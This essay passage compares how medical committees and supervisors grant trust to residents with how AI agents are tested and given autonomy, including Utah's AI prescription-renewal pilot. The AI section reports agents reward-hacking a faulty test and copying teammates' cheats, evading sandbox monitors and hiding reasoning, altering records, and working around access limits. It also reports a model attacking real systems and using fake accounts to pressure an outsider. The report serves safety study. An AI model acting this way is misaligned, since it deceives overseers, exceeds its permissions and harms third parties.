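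Both patterns can be true if committees rate residents candidly but promote them anyway. The American committees in the 2020 study reported supervision levels to researchers, and ACGME did not require programs to base advancement even on the competency ratings it did collect. So a committee could record that a resident still needed supervision with mental health problems and let the resident graduate a few weeks later. Neither study reports how many residents a committee held back, which would be the most direct test of whether committees ratify expected progress.

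A committee's recommendation may not be final. In *Justifications for discrepancies* (2019), program directors sometimes changed recommendations about whether a resident could supervise others. They mostly cited performance when they raised a recommendation, and more often cited experience when they lowered one.

### Committee levels and bedside ratings of the same residents

The best direct comparison comes from an emergency medicine program with 48 residents. Regan, Cope and colleagues (2017), in *Do End-of-Rotation and End-of-Shift Assessments Inform Clinical Competency Committees' (CCC) Decisions?*, compared 5,234 assessments gathered over two years with the proficiency levels the committee assigned every six months. Both sets of ratings covered the same residents over the same period, though proficiency is not the same as permission to work alone.

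| Compared with the committee's level | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Supervisors' end-of-shift ratings | 0.49 to 0.62 |
| Nurses' end-of-rotation ratings | 0.40 to 0.73 |
| Supervising doctors' end-of-rotation ratings | 0.71 to 0.84 |
| The committee's own level six months earlier | 0.83 to 0.92 |

End-of-shift ratings, the ones made closest to the bedside, had a fairly weak link with the committee's decision. One reason is that supervisors chose the lowest answer only about 1.5 percent of the time, and changing its wording from "No" to "Emerging" made no difference. Because nearly all residents got high ratings, the ratings could do little to distinguish one resident from another.

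The committee's decisions correlated most strongly with its own earlier decisions. Members could see the previous levels during the meeting, and Regan and colleagues suggest hiding them to find out whether they bias the new ones. Some of the correlation must be legitimate, because a resident who was ahead of the others in December will usually still be ahead in May. The residents were also in four different years of training, and seniority alone would keep many of them in the same order.

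End-of-shift ratings were most weakly related to the committee's levels for patient safety and accountability. This surprised Regan and colleagues, who had expected direct observation to be the best way to assess professionalism. A single shift may include too few situations that test a resident's reliability. Supervisors may also notice more than they record.

### Doubts that nobody writes down

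Surgery records from Southern Illinois University suggest that supervisors leave some deficiencies out of their ratings of residents. In *Do individual attendings' post-rotation performance ratings detect residents' clinical performance deficiencies?* (2004), Schwind, Williams and colleagues reviewed 1,986 ratings by individual attendings and found that only 13 noted a deficit. Among the residents the faculty later decided needed remedial work, 18 percent had no rating that pointed to the problem. A rating of "good" or lower predicted a negative decision at the end of the year.

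Attendings caught weak technical skill more often than poor professional behavior. More of the written comments supported the eventual finding of a deficit in technical skill than contradicted it, but the reverse was true for professional behavior. Many deficiencies became apparent only when the attendings talked at the annual meeting. Schwind and colleagues acknowledge that the discussion could have led the group to a wrong conclusion, but they believe the deficiencies were real.

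*Assessing how well three evaluation methods detect deficiencies in medical students' professionalism* (Hemmer, Hawkins and colleagues, 2000) reports a similar finding among 18 students who had failed to complete an internal medicine placement satisfactorily because of unprofessional behavior. Face-to-face evaluation sessions detected the problems better than checklists or written comments did, and nearly a quarter of the instructors raised them only in those sessions. Since every student had a confirmed problem, the study can't show how often such sessions produce false accusations.

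Supervisors have several reasons to discuss a trainee aloud rather than in writing. Van Enk and ten Cate argue that supervisors know more about a trainee than they can put into words, and that a judgment can rest on knowledge even when the person making it can't explain it. Supervisors also prefer not to write down some things they could put into words, because the form becomes part of an institutional record. Members of the Canadian committee had the same reluctance about negative comments, because they worried about the permanence of official documents and whether their own impressions were fair.

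Attendings can rate a resident's skill more easily than they can record doubts about his honesty. Suppose a resident reports a normal potassium, and his attending looks it up and finds that it was low. He may have lied or misread the screen. She can rate how much help he needed that day without accusing him of anything, but to record her doubt, she would have to write that he might be dishonest, based on one number. She leaves it out, and the committee receives a form with a good rating for managing heart failure and no mention of her doubt.

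A committee may learn little about a trainee's skill from the attending's tick on an assessment form. As van Enk and ten Cate point out, the attending may have taken over only because the operating room was running late.

Committees seem to respond to doubts about a resident when someone writes them down. In *A Signal Through the Noise*, Odorizzi, Cheung and colleagues (2020) gave 25 Canadian program directors and senior faculty 12 invented resident files. When a file showed normal progress, reviewers concluded 92 percent of the time that the resident needed little or no extra help. Adding a concern about professionalism reduced that consistency by 34 percent, but made little difference for residents who were already struggling. The reviewers worked alone on hypothetical cases, but the result suggests that much of the information about character is lost before the file reaches the committee.

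Countries differ on whether members may fill the gap by speaking up. According to Tam and colleagues, ACGME accepts that informal knowledge can be useful, while Canada's Royal College has said committees should use only what was documented before the meeting. Under the Canadian rule, the attending's doubt about the potassium result would count only if she had written it down.

### Many observers or one at the bedside

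The main argument for committees is that they can combine several weak signals into a strong one. Suppose 5 percent of residents are unreliable, and an unreliable resident makes half of his attendings uneasy, while a reliable one makes a tenth of them uneasy. If one attending feels uneasy, the chance that the resident is unreliable rises to 21 percent, which is too low to justify a permanent accusation. If three attendings independently feel uneasy, the chance rises to 87 percent, but they can learn this only by sharing their concerns.

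In a mild example from the Canadian meeting, one member said that a trainee could "get intense sometimes" and asked whether anyone else had noticed. Another had, and described a patient for whom the trainee had been uncomfortable with a less aggressive treatment. They concluded that the trainee had trouble with uncertainty and was not being rude. When a different member complained that a trainee's letters were too long, the others disagreed and the committee dropped the matter.

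This calculation assumes that the attendings formed their judgments independently. If the second and third became uneasy only because they had heard the first, the chance is still 21 percent, but the committee may feel as sure as if it were 87 percent. Schumacher and Kinnear (2020), in *Is the proof in the PUDding?*, warn that spoken remarks can bring in hearsay and prejudice about race, gender or age. They think the risk is greater in large programs, where the other members may not know the trainee well enough to object. In Tam and colleagues' study, all seven members had usually supervised every trainee.

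That committee had ways of limiting the damage. Members usually commented only on trainees they had worked with, were expected to have raised any major problem with the trainee first, and left out of the final report anything that others didn't recognize. Leaving out such comments protects a trainee from one hostile supervisor, but it could also protect a dishonest trainee, because only one person may have witnessed a lie.

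Pooling should also reduce the effect of one strict or generous attending, although none of these studies tested whether it does. Even in theory, pooling can't remove a prejudice that most members share. Schumacher's group found that the 52 papers it reviewed hardly discussed bias or fairness, so there is little evidence on whether committees treat women and minority residents more equally than individual attendings do.

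A bedside supervisor can consider circumstances that a committee can't foresee. A committee that permits a resident to place central lines alone has an ordinary patient in mind, and can't know that tonight's patient bleeds easily or that the resident has been awake for 20 hours. The Dutch faculty therefore had good reason to want to be able to withdraw independence. But an attending who met the resident yesterday knows tonight's patient much better than she knows the resident, and she may never open the file in which six colleagues recorded what he does when a line placement goes wrong.

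If an attending overrides a resident's formal permission without saying so, the resident may not know which judgment applies. According to *Formal Versus Informal Judgments*, uncertainty about what residents may do alone can endanger patients. For example, a resident with formal permission to place central lines might reasonably start without phoning, while the attending at home assumes he would call first about that particular patient.

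## Tests of AI systems for the same cues

Attendings and committees judge residents on incomplete records, because nobody watches most of the work and some doubts are never written down. People now face a similar decision about AI agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps by running software, searching the web or sending messages. An agent can work for hours on its own, and the person who set the task has to decide how much of the result to check. The agent's answers and actions come from a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text. The best-known models are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini.

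Of the four dimensions from the Canadian fieldwork, knowledge and skill are the easiest to test in a model, and developers routinely publish scores for them. Discernment, truthfulness and conscientiousness take more work to test, but an agent, unlike a resident, usually leaves a log of what it did.

### Declining to answer

A simple test of discernment is to ask a model hard questions and count how often it declines to answer instead of getting them wrong. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, does this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions. Models gain points for right answers and lose them for wrong ones, and declining doesn't change their score. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate," which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly.

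In September 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed was 1 percent, for a model called MiniCPM5-1B, and the next two were 12 and 13 percent. Other figures from the same month imply a rate of about 73 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which answered the most questions correctly.

Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, a model with a rate of 5 percent gives 2 wrong answers and declines 38 times, while a model with a rate of 60 percent gives 24 wrong answers and declines 16 times. So 2 of the first model's 62 answers are wrong, compared with 24 of the second model's 84. As with the two residents who flagged different shares of their errors, extra knowledge only slowly makes up for this difference. At the same rate, the second model would have to answer about 97 questions correctly to give only 2 wrong answers.

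A low rate isn't enough to make a model useful. The model with the lowest rate was tiny and was not among those with the most correct answers. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, much like a resident who phones a supervisor about every patient. The rate also doesn't show how many of the declined questions the model would have answered correctly.

The combined score has the opposite weakness, since a model can score well while guessing often. In Artificial Analysis's September results, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67 percent of the questions correctly, the highest at the time, and scored 43, one point behind the leader. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model answered about 24 percent wrong and declined only about 9 percent. It therefore guessed on about 24 of every 33 questions it didn't answer correctly, which gives the rate of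 73 percent. Scores had still risen a long way. When the benchmark was new, only four of 40 models gave more right answers than wrong ones, and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

Whether a model should guess depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *k* points and declining earns nothing. A model with probability *p* of being right gains *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average by answering, so it should answer only if:

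*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

On an ordinary exam, wrong answers carry no penalty (*k* is 0), so guessing can only raise the score. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer only when it is more than 50 percent likely to be right. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm, the threshold rises to 90 percent. Following this rule requires calibration, which means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90 percent confidence are correct. A high hallucination rate could come from poor calibration, or from training that rewarded guessing even though the model's confidence is accurate.

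Discernment also requires a resident to notice trouble in the middle of a task and call someone. The equivalent for an AI agent is to stop and report that something is wrong. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report the fault. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault in all 84 cases where it could see that a teammate had cheated successfully.

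### Comparing an account with the log

An attending who suspects that a resident never looked up a patient's potassium has to ask him, and he may lie. If an AI agent had done the work, she could open its log, which lists the files it read, the commands it ran and the results. If the agent reports that all the tests passed, a reviewer can check the log for the test run. The reviewer can also check all 40 statements in a report, while an attending on rounds might verify four.

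On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic describes AI agents failing this kind of check by altering records, hiding a code change and mislabeling a transcript. These were case studies of what can go wrong, so they don't show how often agents do this in ordinary work.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's automated monitoring found clearly dishonest behavior in fewer than 0.0002 percent of completions (single outputs of the model) and attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent. At a rate of 2 in a million, the upper limit for dishonesty, an agent that produced 1,000 completions a day would produce one clearly dishonest output about every 500 days, but 100,000 such agents would produce about 200 a day. The monitor can count only the dishonesty it recognizes, just as supervisors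 can describe only the lies they have discovered.

The log may be incomplete. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, mentions that OpenAI caught GPT-6 Astra agents trying to alter records of their work. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, found no evidence that the agents had succeeded in tampering with their written reasoning.

That reasoning matters because many models write out their thinking before they act, and a reviewer can read it for signs of intent. If an agent reports a wrong number, its reasoning may show whether it misread the file or made the number up, which an attending can rarely establish about a resident. But models increasingly don't need to write their reasoning down. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, measured how hard a math problem models could solve without writing out any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved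 problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed at most 6-minute problems. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) concluded in the institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

Another of the institute's tests shows what a reviewer can miss by seeing only a model's actions. According to 凤凰网, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, while an automated monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. Claude Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of all runs. The monitor caught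 nearly all of the most complicated escapes.

### Stopping at a restriction

The resident who went home without repeating a blood test did too little. In several AI incidents in 2026, agents made the opposite mistake and carried on when they should have stopped.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude. It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It submitted sensitive forms on real websites. It worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to evade its web tool's limits. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that one of the submissions was an invented tip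 to the police, which is also a failure of truthfulness.

Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. A resident who borrows a colleague's password to see a test result may not do much harm either, but the attending would want to know about it before letting him do riskier work unsupervised.

More serious cases came from tests of hacking ability. In July, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet connection on. In Anthropic's account, the models never tried to hide what they had done and sometimes tried to stop the task. But Claude Mythos 5 still attacked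 when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. A model, like a resident, can be open about what it did and still fail to respect limits.

UK AISI had a similar incident that month. Its *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off, to find out what they can do. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a software project run by a real person unconnected to the test, then created fake accounts to press that person to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in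 AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

To find out whether this was a one-off, the institute's researchers built 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a permitted target and a chance to attack somebody outside the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When a model held back, the researchers also checked its reasoning for the main reason it gave.

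| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
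| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column matters as much as the percentages. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have a clean record, but GPT-5.5 refrained mostly because it expected the attack to fail. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that such a model might attack more often where attacking is easier. A supervisor has the same problem judging a resident who has never done a procedure without permission but has never had the chance to.

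### Steps that nobody checks

Conscientiousness also means doing work properly when nobody will notice the difference. Vaid's experiments come close to testing this, because cheating on the faulty test broke a rule but satisfied the automatic check. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated in 7 percent of cases when it worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams whose members could see one another's submissions, and 33 percent cheated in the first round, before there were any submissions to see.

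Vaid traced the difference to a single line in the team's instructions, which told agents that any code that passed the tests they could see would be accepted. Agents working alone with that line cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68. The rule against cheating was the same throughout, but telling agents what the check measured led many of them to work toward passing it.

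Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents that then saw them still cheated. Vaid thinks agents may treat the record both as permission to cheat and as a method, since it shows them working code that passes. Warnings from honest teammates worked better than rejection. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning and 2 after two.

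These agents had the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training, whether they worked alone or in a team. So an accurate test of an agent on its own can still badly mislead someone who plans to use it in a group. The size of the effect depends on the model, and Opus 5.5 never cheated. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites other research in which an earlier one, Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did. All the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test.

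Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested four models for sabotage, which means deliberately doing assigned research badly. The results were somewhat reassuring. They found no confirmed case, although some models often refused the work. Refusal is far easier for a supervisor to deal with than sabotage, because she knows at once that the work hasn't been done.

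In a more direct test of conscientiousness, an evaluator would give an agent a job with 20 required steps and tell it which ten a grader will check. The log would show whether the agent did the other ten as carefully. Repeating the job with a different ten checked would separate steps the agent skips because they are hard from steps it skips because nobody is looking.

### How training on approval weakens language cues

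Canadian supervisors judged trainees partly by how they talked. Judging an AI model this way can mislead, even though language is most of what it produces, because developers train models to produce work that people prefer. In a common method, people compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one, and the developer adjusts the model to give more answers like the ones they chose. People who can't check whether an answer is true choose partly on how it sounds. As Vaid notes, citing earlier research, one result is that models tend to agree with their users.

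The training can reward any cue that people associate with trustworthiness, including an orderly structure, a confident tone and a modest remark about what the model hasn't verified. Suppose that half of all answers are careful, and that 60 percent of careful answers and 10 percent of careless ones contain such a remark. An answer with the remark then has an 86 percent chance of being careful. If training raises the figures to 90 and 85 percent, because people like the remark wherever it appears, that chance falls to 51 percent. The remark sounds as honest as before, but an answer that contains it is barely more likely to be careful than an answer picked at random.

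Medical students also learn to sound competent, and their supervisors' approval rewards it. But a student gets feedback from a few dozen supervisors, some of whom then examine the patient themselves. A model's training can draw on very many comparisons, many made by people who see only the text. Training on tasks with checkable results should do less to make a model's answers sound better than they are, although Vaid's agents show that the check has to be good.

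Asking a model what it would do has the same weakness. Järviniemi and colleagues took the worst run from the July incident and restarted it just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, inserting up to 16 pieces of information showing that the person running the software project was real and had nothing to do with the test. In some runs they let the model continue the task with simulated tools, so that nobody could be harmed. In others they asked it about the person and the limits of the exercise.

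After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But when it continued with the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK," it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that an attack would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, the gap between answers and behavior was clear in three models. Some attendings interviewed by Hauer and colleagues assessed a resident by discussing hypothetical cases. Mythos 5 would have given the right answers in such a discussion, so the method would have badly mispredicted its behavior.

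A resident can also say one thing and do another, but the researchers could look more closely at why the model did. Mythos 5 often justified its attack by claiming that the person it targeted was simulated. In one case, it concluded that an AI must be running the project because it contained an instruction file for Claude, although human programmers who use Claude also keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument like this one. All of them supported the conclusion that the person was simulated, which allowed the task to continue, whereas carelessness should have produced some mistakes in the other direction.

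Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training for task completion causes it, though they had little direct evidence about the training. It is also a problem for anyone who relies on the log, because a monitor that finds a plausible excuse in the reasoning may accept it. Anthropic's own monitor would probably have missed a similar incident for that reason. The experiments covered only hacking exercises, so the gap between answers and actions may be smaller in other work.

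### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is an AI system's recognition or suspicion that somebody is testing it. It raises the same concern as a resident who takes more care on shifts they know an assessor will observe. cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that a model may state its suspicion in its answer or written reasoning, or show it only in its internal activity. The suspicion does no damage if the model behaves the same way regardless, as Anthropic says it wants Claude to do.

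AI systems now very commonly suspect that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96 percent of runs in a pre-release test. The model may have considered the possibility without believing it, and the figure comes from a single test.

Even so, tests could greatly understate how often a model breaks rules. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10 percent of runs when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of test runs, the testers will see about 4 violations in 1,000 runs and might conclude that the model is nearly safe. In real use, if it never suspected a test, it would break the rule in about 100 of every 1,000 runs.

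Test awareness makes it hard to interpret the most encouraging result in the table above, the fall in attacks after Mythos 5. The possibility of an alignment test, one that checks whether a model respects its limits, appeared in that model's reasoning in only 2 percent of the simulated exercises. It appeared much more often in the reasoning of the newer Claude models, which attacked rarely or never. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore couldn't tell whether the newer models had better values or were better at recognizing tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and the institute over whether improved training or test awareness explains the fall.

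A simulated test could also exaggerate the danger, because a model that thinks its surroundings are fake may do things it wouldn't do to real people. In 89 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that the results it was getting back were fabricated, which makes its attack rate of 32 percent hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence. Mythos 5 had also claimed that its target was simulated when it was a real person.

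Developers have known for some time that models can recognize tests. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted in October 2025, Anthropic said it had withheld full results from one set of extreme scenarios because Claude Haiku 4.5 had so clearly recognized them as tests. More recently, the company looked at models' internal activity and found signs that awareness of being tested had influenced a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. As cheema points out, these figures don't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much, which is what testers most need to know.

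Attendings get around the problem with residents by checking their work without being seen. With AI, evaluators can study logs of real work or build tests that a model can't distinguish from real work. Such tests get harder to build as models improve. Telling models about monitoring also changes what they write. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they were told they were being monitored, 凤凰网 reports.

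### Thousands of runs, but a new trainee each time

A tester can still learn some things about an AI model that no attending could learn about a resident, because the tester can run the same case thousands of times and change one detail, such as how sick the patient is. If a resident has placed 12 central lines without a serious mistake, his true rate of serious mistakes could still plausibly be as high as 22 percent. If a model gets through 3,000 runs of a case without one, the corresponding limit is 0.1 percent. That figure applies only to the case tested, and doesn't show how the model will behave once a teammate has cheated.

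Developers can also read logs on a scale that no hospital could match. After its July disclosure, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four because it overlooked a whole set of logs. Because Claude did most of the close reading, anyone who relies on the result is also trusting Claude, much as an intensive care attending may rely on the fellow's opinion of a resident.

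Personal consequences give supervisors a reason to trust residents that they don't have with AI models. A resident who invents a blood result risks his license and career, so he has a reason to be honest even when he could get away with a lie. People can restrict what a model may do, as Anthropic did when it cut live web access in its internal tests, and they can hold the company responsible, but neither affects the model the way fear of dismissal affects a doctor.

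A model may not carry its experience forward either. In Vaid's experiments, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, 39 percent did, close to the 32 percent among agents whose earlier problem had come with an empty record. Starting afresh reduced cheating in this case, but it would lose good lessons just as easily.

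Grounded trust also assumes that the person who earned it will stay much the same. A PGY3 is the same doctor as a year earlier, with the same habits and a little more skill, but a new version of a model can behave quite differently from the old one under almost the same name. In the simulated hacking exercises, the attack rate fell from 60 percent for Mythos 5 to 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from 0 percent for GPT-5.5 to 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Months of faultless work by GPT-5.5 would not have been a good reason to trust its successors.

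Testers can rerun every old test on each new version, which would be impossible with each year's new residents. But the results may not be comparable between versions. An exercise that Mythos 5 rarely suspected of being an alignment test is more informative about Mythos 5 than about a later model that often recognizes it as one.

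## How people have extended unsupervised work to AI systems

Tests leave a lot uncertain about how AI systems behave when nobody is checking, but people already give these systems some freedom to act. Two cases have enough data to compare with medical training. In Utah, the company Doctronic's AI system renews prescriptions under an agreement that reduces doctors' supervision in stages. Programmers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, decide how many of its actions to approve one by one.

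### Proposals to entrust or license AI

Some of the researchers who study trust in residents, including ten Cate and Hauer, want to apply the same ideas to AI. Their paper with Gin, O'Sullivan and others, *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), adapts EPAs to AI tools used in educating health professionals, such as programs that screen applications to medical school. They argue that schools need safeguards because these tools reveal little about their accuracy, sources or biases. The proposal does not cover patient care.

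If each task had its own EPA, a medical school could let an AI system flag incomplete applications without review but have a person read every application the system recommends rejecting. Flagging incomplete applications well would not be a reason to let the system reject applicants without a human reader.

*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania and other experts don't oppose AI prescribing, but want it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. An American medical license legally covers almost all of medicine, so patients depend on doctors to attempt only what they are competent to do. A similar license for AI would therefore require evidence that it can judge what it is competent to do, as well as evidence of its knowledge.

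The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all parties had signed by late October 2025, commits the state's licensing division not to take action against Doctronic for using AI to renew prescriptions. The commitment covers only this task and lasts 12 months. Bressman thinks Utah has in effect given a medical license to something that isn't human, but the arrangement is closer to a Dutch committee's permission for a single activity.

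### Three phases of supervision

The service opened in January 2026. A patient proves her identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or its label. The system looks for a more recent prescription in a national database, then asks whether the drug is working, what else she takes, and whether she has had side effects, new illnesses or the recommended blood tests. If clinical guidelines allow it, the system prepares a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances.

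*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports 192 permitted drugs. Most are for common conditions such as high blood pressure, but the list also includes blood thinners and flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms. The agreement reduces supervision as follows.

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
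| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month |

The phases resemble the stages by which a resident earns permission to place central lines, but the agreement sets no pass marks. For instance, Doctronic has to report how often doctors agree with the AI, but the agreement doesn't specify what rate would allow less supervision. Some other measures, such as patient satisfaction and speed, have little to do with safety.

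The first phase is also short for such a long list of drugs, since 250 patients spread evenly would be little more than one per drug. Even if doctors found no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could plausibly be as high as 1.2 percent. In the third phase, if the system made the same mistake with ten patients in a month, the doctors' sample would include at least one of those patients only 40 to 65 percent of the time.

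Press accounts describe a stricter first phase. According to Fortune (2026), doctors review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, which would give them many more cases to judge. Either way, the AI had prescribed little or nothing on its own by mid-year. In July, Perrone reported that doctors were still reviewing every renewal and that Doctronic expected to move to full automation soon. In October, *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) still described the reduction in human oversight as a plan. The published results therefore mostly show how the AI performs under supervision.

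### What agreement with doctors can show

ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* reports that in the pilot's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and passed the other 28 percent to a doctor, for reasons such as the need for new blood tests. Doctors agreed with 91 percent of the recommendations to renew. Yesil reports that agreement rose to 97 percent after a second review.

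The second figure is less impressive than it seems. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that reviewers look again at cases where the doctor and the AI disagreed. This second review can only raise the agreement rate. Suppose the AI recommends 1,000 renewals and the first doctor disagrees with 90. If the second review settles 60 of those in the AI's favor, the agreement rate rises from 91% to 97%. Nobody looks again at the other 910, so any mistakes that the AI and the first doctor both made still count as agreement.

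The first doctor may share the AI's mistakes for two reasons. She sees its recommendation before deciding, and in the experiment described earlier, residents tended to accept suggested diagnoses, even wrong ones. She may also have only the information the AI collected, much like an attending who hears about a patient only from the resident.

The reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, though the state has begun an independent review. *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), on Azra Bihorac's site Nonalgorithmic, summarizes later figures that local journalists obtained from the state. There were 2,317 requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. In 13 of the renewals that the state's volunteer clinicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and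 had safety concerns. That is at least 2.2 percent of completed renewals if the clinicians reviewed all of them.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones, because the AI completed at most 26 percent of requests but had recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases. Many patients may have given up or failed the identity check before the AI reached a decision, in which case the 72 percent would be a share of a much smaller number of requests.

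The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. The worst disagreements between the AI and doctors carried a "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found weaknesses, but the state thought its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

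Judging the AI fairly would also require comparing it with ordinary renewals. Doctronic argued in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. The AI's first result would be quite good if two doctors would agree on only 91 percent of renewals, but poor if they would agree on 99 percent.

### Objections from doctors

Patients' health can change between renewals. Alan Smith, a family physician who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, told the Associated Press that he often finds such changes when he sees people after six months. Some drugs on the list also require regular blood tests. Researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine, quoted in Nonalgorithmic, found no public evidence that the system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes, and wrote that rules cannot escalate a case based on data the system does not have.

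The AI can't solve this problem of discernment by being cautious. Suppose a patient's last blood test showed that her dose of thyroid hormone was too high, but nobody told her. She truthfully answers that she has had the test and feels fine. The AI therefore has no reason to call a doctor, and a doctor who reads only her answers wouldn't see the problem either. A resident with access to her record could have looked up the result.

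Responsibility is also less clear than in a teaching hospital. Under the Utah agreement, a doctor can be the named prescriber for the AI's renewals without dealing with the patients, and the licensing division won't discipline the doctor for that alone. This removes one of the personal risks that make attendings careful. Patients keep their legal right to sue, and Doctronic has malpractice insurance, but the company's terms of service cap damages and require arbitration, according to the JAMA Internal Medicine article.

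On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the program. They complained that nobody had consulted the board, and warned that patients who keep renewing without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused the next day, saying that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the pilot was safe because doctors still approved every renewal. Doctors will no longer approve every renewal once phase 2 begins.

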